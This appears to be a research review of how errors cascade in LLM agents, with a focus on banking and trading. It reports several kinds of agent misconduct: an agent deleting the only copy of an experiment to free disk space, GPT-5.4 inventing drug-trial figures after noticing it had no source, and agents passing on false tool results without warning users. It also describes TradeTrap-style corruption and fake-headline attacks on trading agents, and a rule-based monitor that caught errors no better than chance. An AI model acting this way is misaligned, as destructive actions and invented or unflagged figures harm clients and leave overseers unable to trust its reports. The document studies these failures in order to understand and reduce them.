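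Automatic methods have become better at finding the step that caused a failure in this collection. The best method in 2025 found the exact step in 14.2% of runs, and Deng and colleagues reached 52.7% in 2026 by tracing which steps used the results of other steps. Longer runs remain much harder. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method they tested found the root cause in 13.2% of runs, and their own method found it in 24.1%.

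Much higher scores on another collection, Who&When Pro, should be treated with caution. *ReCast* (2026) reports that researchers made the collection's 12,326 failures by inserting one error into each of many successful runs. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in up to 80.3% of a sample of these failures. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that in two of the collection's agent systems, a simple classifier could find 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. The classifier read the reasoning at each step separately, so it was picking up traces of the insertion. On a different collection, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

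### What the samples leave out

The largest gap in the evidence concerns runs that change outside systems. None of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied altered a shared or third-party system, and the terminal tasks run in isolated containers. An agent in a container can delete a file, notice the problem and start again, and the run still counts as a recovery. The bank's agent can't start again once its orders have reached the market, so recovery rates in these tests are probably higher than they would be in work with outside consequences.

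An agent can also do permanent damage while solving its task. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the agent finished its task and the run counted as solved. Between 3 and 14 of the 1,151 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. That is a small share, but the test environments held little of value to destroy.

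The samples also underrepresent very long runs. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters. A hidden mistake has more time to spread in a long run, and agents that get stuck and never finish may be especially common in the excluded runs.

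## What happens when researchers plant a single error?

The record of a failed run doesn't show whether one mistake caused the next or the task was too hard. To separate the two, researchers have the same model attempt the same task twice, plant an error in one of the runs, and compare the results. The task is equally hard both times, so its difficulty can't explain why agents fail more often with the error. In the experiments on running totals and failed solutions, researchers planted errors in a model's history. In other experiments, they planted them in tools and in teams of agents.

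If both runs in a pair succeed or both fail, the error made no visible difference. Researchers therefore count the pairs in which only the run with the error fails, subtract those in which only the clean run fails, and divide by the total number of pairs. The subtraction corrects for chance, since a model can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time even when nothing has changed.

### One wrong argument in the first tool call

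Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave agents simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. When an agent made its first tool call, the test program changed one argument (a value passed to the tool, such as a city or a date) before the tool ran. The new value was valid but wrong. For example, London became Manchester, or a date moved by 180 days. The agent then received the tool's answer to the altered request and carried on.

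Seven models produced 1,085 pairs of runs:

| | Right with the planted error | Wrong with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 230 | 286 |
| Wrong without it | 47 | 522 |

Planting the error raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Of the 516 tasks that agents got right without the error, they got more than half (286) wrong with it. In 157 of those cases, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. In another 39, it refused to complete the task. Refusals count as wrong answers, although a bank would much prefer a refusal to a false number.

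The 22-point figure includes many runs in which the altered call never ran or another call failed. In 376 pairs, the run with the error made at least one call and every call was valid. Wrong answers in this group rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. The larger figure is a better guide to what happens once a false value gets through, but it is not a clean causal estimate, because Gurram chose the pairs based on what happened after the error was introduced.

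The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Pairs | Wrong without the error | Wrong with it | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 175 | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 175 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 175 | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 175 | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
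| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 175 | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

The last two models look robust only because they rarely used the tools successfully, and an error can't spread through a tool call that never runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the error. It usually wrote its tool request and final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. Many of GPT-4o-mini's calls were invalid.

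The harness also made the agents worse by not telling them which arguments each tool expected. When Gurram supplied that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without planted errors rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The models are also old, and each model tried each version of a task only once. The experiment is good evidence that a single wrong value can spoil a task, but the size of the effect could be quite different for a current agent in a better harness.

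### Why language-model judges missed the effect

A panel of three language models also judged the 1,085 pairs. By their count, the planted error raised the share of wrong answers from 67.2% to 69.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references only described the task. One read "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and gave no temperature, so a judge could not tell whether an answer used Mumbai's temperature or another city's. The judges also marked most answers wrong in both versions, which left few that the error could turn from right to wrong.

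A simpler method, which checked the answer for words from the reference, even counted 3.2 points fewer wrong answers with the planted error than without it. An answer about the wrong city can still share many words with a description of the task.

Gurram's own scoring program could recompute what the tools should have returned. It checked that the right tools had run with the right arguments, that the agent had made only the requested changes, and that the values in the answer matched the correct output. Three people also labelled a sample of 100 answers, but they saw only the same uninformative references as the judges. The program disagreed with their majority label on 18 answers. The recomputed output supported the program on 16 of these, and the other two were ambiguous.

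A model judging the portfolio memo would have the same problem. The memo answers the bank's request in the right form, and a judge comparing the two would have no correct forecast to check the memo against.

### A monitor that did no better than chance

Gurram also tested a monitor, a small program with fixed rules that withheld an agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. Any monitor that withholds answers will let fewer wrong ones through, so the fair comparison is with a program that withholds as many answers at random.

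On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong ones. Some of this difference comes from variation between the two runs, so the monitor may not be worse than chance, but there is no sign that it is better.

Neither rule is well suited to catching a wrong but valid argument. The altered call runs normally, so it causes no tool error. The rule about tool errors acted in 3.2% of runs with a planted argument and in 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without one. The number returned for the wrong city passes the other rule because it appears in a tool result. That rule might have caught the bank's 8% on the assumption sheet, since no file contained it. By the time of the memo, however, the optimiser had turned the 8% into new figures,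 which did come from a tool. The rule was also crude, reacting to list numbering and parts of dates.

### When a tool returns a false result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, left the agent's request alone and changed the tool's reply. They tested 14 models on factual questions with web search, on summaries of documents that a second model had read, and on arithmetic with a code executor, which runs short programs. For each tool they replaced the relevant part of a correct reply with a plausible false version, and measured how often the agent used it in its final answer:

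| Tool | All items | Items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because the false search result displaced an answer that the model could already give. An agent has good reason to rely on a search result over a vague memory, but all 14 models answered correctly without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. Several changed their answer to a monkey called Albert II when they were given the altered results.

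Agents accepted absurd results less often, but they did not reliably reject them. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. When the code executor's number was wrong by a factor of two or more, they used it 24.5% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also accepted plausible false search results about half the time.

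Many agents noted that something was wrong but used the result anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the runs where the models accepted a false number from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for one model and 96% for the other, and included the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that used a false search result or number included a warning to the user. A later step that receives only the answer can therefore get the error without the correction or doubt recorded in the agent's reasoning.

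The source of the number also seems to matter. In a comparison of six models, agents accepted 40.2% of the false numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Search results showed no such gap. Trust in the code executor probably explains the difference, but this is not proven, because the two conditions also differed in whether the agent had tools available. Telling agents to verify conflicting results reduced acceptance of false numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%.

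Some tasks needed both a retrieved fact and a calculation. When both tools returned false results, average accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

Agents recovered much better in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), which had two Claude models solve 31 mathematics problems and falsified at most one tool result in each run. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the problems it completed fell from 100% without a false result to 72.4% with one, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%. When the harness made the models reconsider their work before submitting it, both were right every time despite the false results. When checking was optional, their accuracy was between 79% and 85%, mainly because they often didn't check.

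These recoveries depended on easy conditions, and each group contained fewer than 30 scored runs. The models could do most of the problems without a tool. The tool also returned the correct value if the agent repeated the identical call, which happened in 11 of the 55 runs where agents had to reconsider. In the arithmetic tests by Yang and colleagues, the code executor altered every number it printed, so running the program again could not fix the problem.

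### How an error spreads between agents

In a team of AI agents, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested teams built with six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five frameworks, including some with a reviewer on the team, every agent did. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did.

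In the two frameworks where a manager passes messages to and from the workers, an error that began with the manager reached the whole team. An error that began with a worker reached an average of 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for when a small error will grow:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

- $\beta$ is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim in one round of messages after reading one other agent that holds it.
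- $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for instance because it checks a source.
- $A$ is a table of which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly the connections multiply a claim as messages go round the team.

The error spreads if agents pass it on faster than they drop it. While few agents hold the claim, a share $1-\delta$ of them keep it each round, and each holder passes it to roughly $\beta\rho(A)$ new agents. The number of holders therefore changes by a factor of $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, which is greater than 1 exactly when the condition holds.

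If five agents all read one another, $\rho(A)$ is 4, because each agent has four readers. For a team like this, the researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 and $\delta$ at 0.025. The left side of the condition is then 1.48, far above 0.025. It is also above 1, so a new claim would spread at first even if every agent forgot it after each round.

The condition fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. No message comes back, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition predicts no growth, whatever $\beta$ is. Yet a planted codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain of five. An error can reach the end of a chain without multiplying, as long as each agent passes it on once. The bank's seven steps form such a chain, so the condition would wrongly make its plan look safe. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated measure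 of risk. The estimates of $\beta$ and $\delta$ above also come from tests with a random codeword, and getting agents to repeat a codeword is easier than persuading them of a false claim.

In a separate test, plain false claims in ordinary messages rarely reached the team's final output. The same kind of claim succeeded in most cases when it came with a phrase such as "per company policy". Those were simulated attacks, but an accidental error can look official too, and a row on the bank's assumption sheet does. (The researchers also tried removing contaminated claims from messages before other agents read them.)

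In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how a planted error affects final answers. They compared paired runs of six kinds of agent team, built from three Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

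This looks much milder than the near-total spread in the six frameworks. One likely reason is that the other agents had a correct copy of the input and could outweigh the one that didn't. An agent can also repeat a false claim without getting the final answer wrong. The bank's assumption sheet is closer to the case where every agent receives the error, because every step that needs a return forecast takes it from that sheet.

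To predict which teams are most sensitive, Yu and colleagues measured how upstream errors change each agent's input and how changes in its input affect its output. They combined these measurements in the order in which the agents run. The predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly from the starting error. Their method predicts the ranking more accurately than the size of the effect.

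Teams of agents don't always make errors worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that arose naturally as agents revised one another's answers to factual questions. In chains of three agents, the hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions seem to have removed some correct material along with the unsupported claims. These agents all had the original question, and their job was to improve the answer, which is not the job of the bank's optimiser.

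### Could the agent have found the error?

An agent that uses a planted error may have ignored evidence against it, failed to look for any, or had none to find. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a count of failures can't distinguish these cases. For a planted error to test whether agents disregard evidence, the paper argues, the agent must have received the evidence before it first used the false information.

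Their own tests take place in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They included a planted error only after showing that an agent could use its normal tools to find evidence against it in time. In one test, the agent asks a tool to change a reservation, and the tool reports success but changes nothing. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs in the main set, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

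| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 failures involved an agent disregarding evidence it had already seen. In most of the others, the agent didn't check in time. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw it in none of its 30.

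Agents chose whether to reread the reservation, so the table alone can't prove that rereading it prevented the error. A further experiment by He and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they removed a cue that encouraged rereading, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

Agents didn't always reject an error when they could see evidence against it. In another test, the tool returned a reservation with a false date that put the return flight before the outbound one. Both dates were in the same record, yet agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. To reject it, an agent had to compare the dates and realise that the trip was impossible.

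By this standard, Gurram's 22 points measure how far an error spreads, not how often agents ignore evidence, because the study did not track when agents received contrary evidence. The results for items that models got right without a tool come closer to measuring ignored evidence, since those models could at least produce the correct answer. The bank's agent had nothing that could refute the 8%, but it could have noticed from the evidence in step 1 that the figure had no source.

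Late evidence can correct an agent's statements without undoing its actions. When agents reread the reservation too late, they had already acted on the false report, but in 26 of 27 runs they no longer endorsed it by the end. In another 17 runs, agents saw the evidence in time but relied on the report anyway, and in 14 of those they still endorsed it at the end.

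## Have agents doing financial work failed in this way?

Agents doing financial work have failed in this way in tests. One agent put unsourced drug-trial figures into a client's table, and a trading agent lost 61% of its simulated money because it was wrong about what it owned. Documented losses from live use are much harder to find.

Different problems can produce the same loss, so it is easy to mistake other failures for cascading errors. If a bank's researchers carefully estimate that a fund will return 6% and it returns 1%, the forecast was poor, but they didn't invent it. An invented input has no evidence behind it, even if it turns out to be right. Whether an error spread to later steps is a separate question. The 8% in the bank illustration was invented and also spread, but in many recorded cases only one of these is clear.

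### A hundred tasks from investment banking

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. Each task starts with a request like one a senior banker would send, and the agent has to deliver finished spreadsheets, slides or reports. It can use the files supplied with the task, a market data service, a company profile tool, and a database of filings with the US securities regulator, the SEC. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average, and up to 21.

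Bankers wrote a separate list of criteria for each task, about 150 on average, and an AI grader marks each criterion as passed or failed. The score is

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the work passes criterion $i$ and 0 if it fails. The weight $w_i$ runs from 1 for something nice to have to 10 for a critical requirement. The grader matched human bankers' marks 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than the bankers matched one another's (84.6%).

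The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 58.1. Lau and colleagues count a task as passed at a score of about 80, and by that standard GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks, or 13% if it had to pass on all three attempts. Only 2% of its deliverables met every critical requirement. In a separate exercise, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and not one rating said that the work could go out as it was. (The headline of The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* overstates the scale of this exercise. About 500 bankers contributed to the benchmark, mostly through surveys and task writing.)

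A deliverable with a serious mistake can still get a high score. If the weights in a task add up to 600, failing one critical criterion lowers the score by 10/600, or 1.7 points out of 100, so a deliverable with one disastrously wrong number could score 98.

### How the failures began

To find out where runs went wrong, Lau and colleagues had a language model read each failed run and pick the earliest step that was clearly mistaken. They grouped these descriptions into types with human review, and a model then assigned each failure to a type:

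| Type of failure | Example | Share for GPT-5.4 | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and formulas | A script crashes, and the agent deletes the faulty line without fixing the problem | 41% | 41% to 72% |
| Reasoning and logic | The agent adds cost savings to revenue | 27% | 9% to 27% |
| Retrieval and persistence | The agent repeats a failed request, then gives up | 18% | 6% to 18% |
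| Grounding and fabrication | The agent fills a gap with an unsupported figure | 13% | 10.5% to 25.3% |

These are shares of classified failures, not of all work. More than 13% of GPT-5.4's failures could have contained invented data, because a run that began with a broken script and invented a number later would count under code. The analysis didn't include rerunning tasks with the first mistake corrected, so it can't show how many later mistakes the first one caused.

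In the merger example, the agent made a reasoning mistake when it added $75 million of expected cost savings to the combined company's revenue instead of subtracting them from operating expenses. Revenue and costs would then both be $75 million too high. If nothing else changed, profit would still be correct, so a reviewer who checked only the earnings would miss the mistake. The profit margin would be wrong, however, because the agent would divide the correct profit by the wrong revenue.

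In another task, the agent gave a company's latest annual revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. A careful reader can see from the conflicting figures that something is wrong, but the slides would not have conflicted if the agent had used one false figure throughout.

### The drug figures with no source

The clearest invented input in *BankerToolBench* comes from a run in which GPT-5.4 had to compare several drugs in a table for a client. The request named eblasakimab, a drug from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, as one of the competitors to include. It also asked for footnotes that cited trial names and sources. The run went as follows:

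1. The agent asked for an ASLAN filing, and the tool replied that the file was not available.
2. The agent wrote that it still needed a firmer source for the drug. It would look for ASLAN under its identification number as a foreign company, "so I can avoid leaning only on memory".
3. Following a hint in the error message, it asked for a list of the company's available filings. The tool worked correctly and returned an empty list.
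4. The agent wrote a program to build the slides and typed specific clinical trial results for eblasakimab into it.
5. The program put the figures into the presentation alongside the data for the other drugs.

The first three steps were sound, with a sensible search that returned a clear result, an empty list. The agent made its first mistake in step 4, when it could instead have left the cells blank, said that the data was unavailable, or looked elsewhere. The request for a complete table with full citations probably made a blank cell look like a failure to follow instructions.

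The agent's remark about memory suggests the model may have recalled some of the figures from its training data, so some could be correct, but the client would have no way to tell. Lau and colleagues point out that a banker under time pressure might not check a trial result for a lesser-known drug.

This is strong evidence that an agent can detect that it lacks a source and still invent an input. It is weaker evidence of a cascade, because the figures moved from a program to a slide, but the published account doesn't show whether they were then used in a valuation or a recommendation.

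### Why a corrected input may not correct the result

Another common fault in the banking tests, entering finished numbers instead of formulas, would make a cascade harder to undo. One task was to build a spreadsheet showing how Datadog's purchase of PagerDuty would affect Datadog's earnings per share, depending on whether it paid in cash, shares or both. Bankers expect to change an assumption in such a spreadsheet and see the results update. The agent wrote a small function for inserting formulas but never used it. Instead, it calculated everything in its own program and pasted in the numbers. The work scored 22 out of 100.

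If a reviewer corrected a wrong purchase price in that spreadsheet, the earnings would not change, because the results are fixed numbers. Someone would have to notice this and rebuild the calculation. Lau and colleagues found that most of the key values in Claude Opus 4.6's financial models, which otherwise looked promising, were also fixed numbers. Live formulas would spread a wrong input through the spreadsheet just as reliably, but correcting that input would update the results that depend on it.

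Missing expertise explains only part of the problem. Scores improved significantly when bankers added background knowledge and formatting advice to the requests, but the remaining errors included broken formulas, unsupported assumptions and files that contradicted each other.

### Scores since April 2026

Newer models do much better on related tests, although none of their scores is directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 58.1. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* lists a *BankerToolBench* score of 76.1 for M3, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in June 2026. MiniMax ran that test itself, using its own M2.7 model as the grader and a different harness. The change of harness probably matters less, because switching between three harnesses changed the scores in the original study by less than 3 points.

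Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark includes 160 investment-banking tasks with exact numerical answers. As of September 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash got everything right on the first attempt in 71.3% of these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 69.3%, and the older Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11.9%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026). However, these tasks are shorter than those in *BankerToolBench*. Lau and colleagues put the average human time for the APEX-Agents banking tasks they examined at about 1.4 hours. In Mercor's sample task, the agent edits an existing merger model and fills in eight numbers, which is easier than building the model from scratch.

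On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 76.67%, on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), a test of building financial models in Excel. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were less than a percentage point behind.

Together, these results make it likely that a current agent would complete far more of the April tasks than GPT-5.4 did. They provide less evidence about invented inputs, because an overall score doesn't distinguish fabricated figures from formula errors. An agent that fails less often could still invent data in a large share of its remaining failures.

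### When a trading agent is wrong about its holdings

Trading adds a source of error that a merger model doesn't have, because each order changes what the agent owns and the next order depends on the agent's record of those holdings. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted one part of a trading agent at a time and compared the result with a clean run. They replayed US share prices for October, gave each agent $5,000, and let it trade shares in about 100 large companies. They tested "adaptive" agents, which chose their own tools and actions, and "procedural" agents, which followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

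In the most damaging test, the researchers altered the holdings that the agent read but kept the true trading record intact. The procedural agent always saw that it owned some of a certain share, however much it had already sold. Suppose it really starts with 10 shares, wants none, and always sees 10. It sells 10 and owns none. At the next step it still sees 10, so it sells 10 more and is now 10 short. After $n$ such sales it holds

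$$10 - 10n$$

shares, although its own record never changes. The test allowed short selling, so nothing stopped the position from growing. The market rose, and the real agent's account fell from $5,000 to about $1,929.

Yan and colleagues report that the agent's timing of purchases and sales was largely unchanged, so this loss did not come from a poor forecast. Each sale would have made sense if the agent had owned the shares. The researchers supplied the false holding and repeated it at every step, which makes the test harsher than a single accidental error that the next accurate reading could correct.

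The adaptive agent had the opposite problem. It always saw its holding of the stock as zero, so it kept buying. Because prices rose, its return went up from 7.81% in the clean run to 9.83%, and anyone who judged it by profit would have concluded that the fault had improved it. But its largest position grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio.

Low profit can also mislead, because it can occur without false input. With no corruption, the procedural agent made 0.91% in the month when the adaptive agent made 7.81%. The procedural agent had only about a fifth of its money in the market on average, and that caution in a rising market is enough to explain its low return.

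False records also did harm when they stayed in the agent's files. Yan and colleagues added invented trades to the history that an agent read at the start of each session. The adaptive agent's return fell to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's fell from 0.99% to a loss of 0.17%. This is closer to a cascade, because each false trade stayed in the history, where the agent could use it in later decisions. But the researchers kept adding false trades, so the experiment can't show how much damage a single one would do.

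### The Apple shares that the agent had already sold

In another *TradeTrap* test, the researchers fed the agent false prices but did not alter its holdings, and the agent made a new error about what it owned. On 22 October, the price tool showed Apple at $100 and Microsoft at $200, about 60% below their earlier prices. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on nine Apple shares and five Microsoft shares. The next day, the tool showed both prices back up, and the agent sold everything. On 24 October, it treated the nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

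The purchase was a reasonable response to a false price, but the agent's own trading history contradicted its belief on 24 October. The agent then based its next decision on that belief, which is a short cascade within a single agent.

Yan and colleagues attribute the agent's confusion to rapid price changes. They may be right, but one run can't establish that, and an agent might also lose track of its holdings in a calm market. The other results cover only one month, exclude trading fees, and include a single return for each condition, so small differences could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 61% loss, which is large and has a clear mechanism.

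### Fifteen designs for trading agents

*TradeTrap* tests a few systems closely. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) looks for missing protections in 15 academic designs, including TradingAgents, FinMem, FinCon and QuantAgent. Wang and Saxena rated each design from its paper, then checked the seven that had released code. Most of the study concerns deliberate attacks, but several of the gaps would also let an accidental error through.

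None of the 15 papers describes a system that both records where information came from and checks it against another source before trading on it. Some designs have several agents debate a trade, which can filter out noise. But if the agents all start from the same plausible, false report, they can still build a trading argument on it and save that argument in memory. Wang and Saxena consider TradingGPT, FinMem and TradingGroup especially exposed to this problem because their memories carry material from one decision to the next.

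Slow decisions can also cause errors, because a price that was accurate when the agent read it may be out of date by the time the agent acts. Even in its fastest configuration, TradingAgents took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision.

Four of the seven code releases lacked a component described in their paper or documentation, sometimes a protection such as QuantAgent's risk agent. None of the seven could send an order to a broker, so the released programs couldn't lose real money without further work. A control that a paper doesn't mention may still exist in some working versions.

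Wang and Saxena then tested how models act on false news. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash shares in one company and a fake headline, and all three models sold all the shares. The models did the same with real hoaxes, including the false press release that cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

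The sales show that a current model may stake a whole position on one unverified input. In the simulated crashes, the harm spread from trader to trader through market prices, so the crashes don't show an early mistake affecting the later steps of one agent's work.

### Losses in live use

To confirm a live case, the operator or an established news outlet would have to show that an agent got a price, a unit or a holding wrong and that its later orders relied on the error. Cases that meet this standard are hard to find. The losses in *TradeTrap* are simulated, and it was people and conventional programs that traded during the Emulex hoax. Knight Capital's 2012 trading losses are well documented, but they also involved conventional software.

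The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. Account statements record trades and losses but not the assumptions behind the trades, so a loss caused by an invented forecast can look like bad luck. Banks may also miss failures or keep quiet about them. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model quickly or a procedure for reporting its failures.

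### How far banks let agents act

In investment banking, people still do most of the analysis. Lau and colleagues describe banks that use AI for separate tasks, such as drafting text, summarising filings and finding data, while bankers review and combine the output. The portfolio-planning system that Ang and colleagues built goes no further than writing a memo for a board. Neither account describes a bank that lets a language-model agent change a client's portfolio without approval.

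Retail trading has moved faster. Wang and Saxena report that some agents already manage real money, and that the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026. That count doesn't show how much money the accounts hold or how often their owners approve orders in advance. Those details matter more than the number of accounts, because an agent that trades without approval can turn an error into a real position in one step. At a bank that requires approval, a person reads the memo first and could catch the error.

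## Can the agent, another model or a person spot the mistake?

The agent, another model and a person can all spot mistakes, but they do much better with evidence beyond the agent's own account of its work. In the bank illustration, searching the research files would reveal that the 8% was invented, but rereading the memo wouldn't.

### When a model reviews its own answer

The simplest check is to ask the agent to review its own work, but in 2023 this often made the answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-review,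 but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, but an agent working in a bank would not have the correct answers to check against.

Models can also miss an error because it appears in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same wrong statement in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%, so these models often had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't use it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, probably because their training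 data contains many examples of corrections.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session, where it reads the work as if someone else had written it. The benefit may be modest for natural mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors they had actually made, presented as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have reached one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on mathematics problems. More than 90% of the checks that followed a first answer left it unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra checking took up between 17% and 48% of the models' output and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Many of the unchanged answers were correct, so the 90% includes checks that had nothing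 to fix. The count also excludes corrections made before the first answer, which may help reasoning models most. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in two older models. After checking, DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting, while QwQ fixed none and changed three correct ones to wrong ones.

A model can question a mistaken belief without giving it up. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles by three open-weight models, whose full reasoning is available to researchers. The models questioned the wrong belief that caused the failure in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts they worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of those they went back to their first idea. In 74% of the attempts, they described details that were not on the screen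 but seemed to support the mistake.

These were all failed attempts, so they can't show how often such models correct themselves successfully. But when a model did switch to the correct belief, it was nearly always because the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Feedback like this helps because it gives the model new information, and program tests can do the same. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend a growing program and gave them one chance to repair it after each failed test. GPT-5 got furthest and had the highest recovery rate, but some smaller models that got less far also recovered well.

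A bank can check the 8% by asking its agent to open the file that contains the figure. The agent then has to return to the research files, where there is no such entry. Asking the agent whether it is sure gives it no new information.

### Can a second model find the first mistake?

Most models are poor at finding where another agent first went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on the runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Each model read the task and the full trajectory, then gave the number of the first wrong step or reported that there was none.

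| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

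(The last column is an estimate based on the paper's other figures.)

The judges often came close to locating the first mistake. GPT-5.5's guess was within three steps of it in 49% of the failed software runs and 54% of the failed terminal runs. The model found the exact step in 63% of the failed biology runs, but there were only 38 of these, and they were much shorter.

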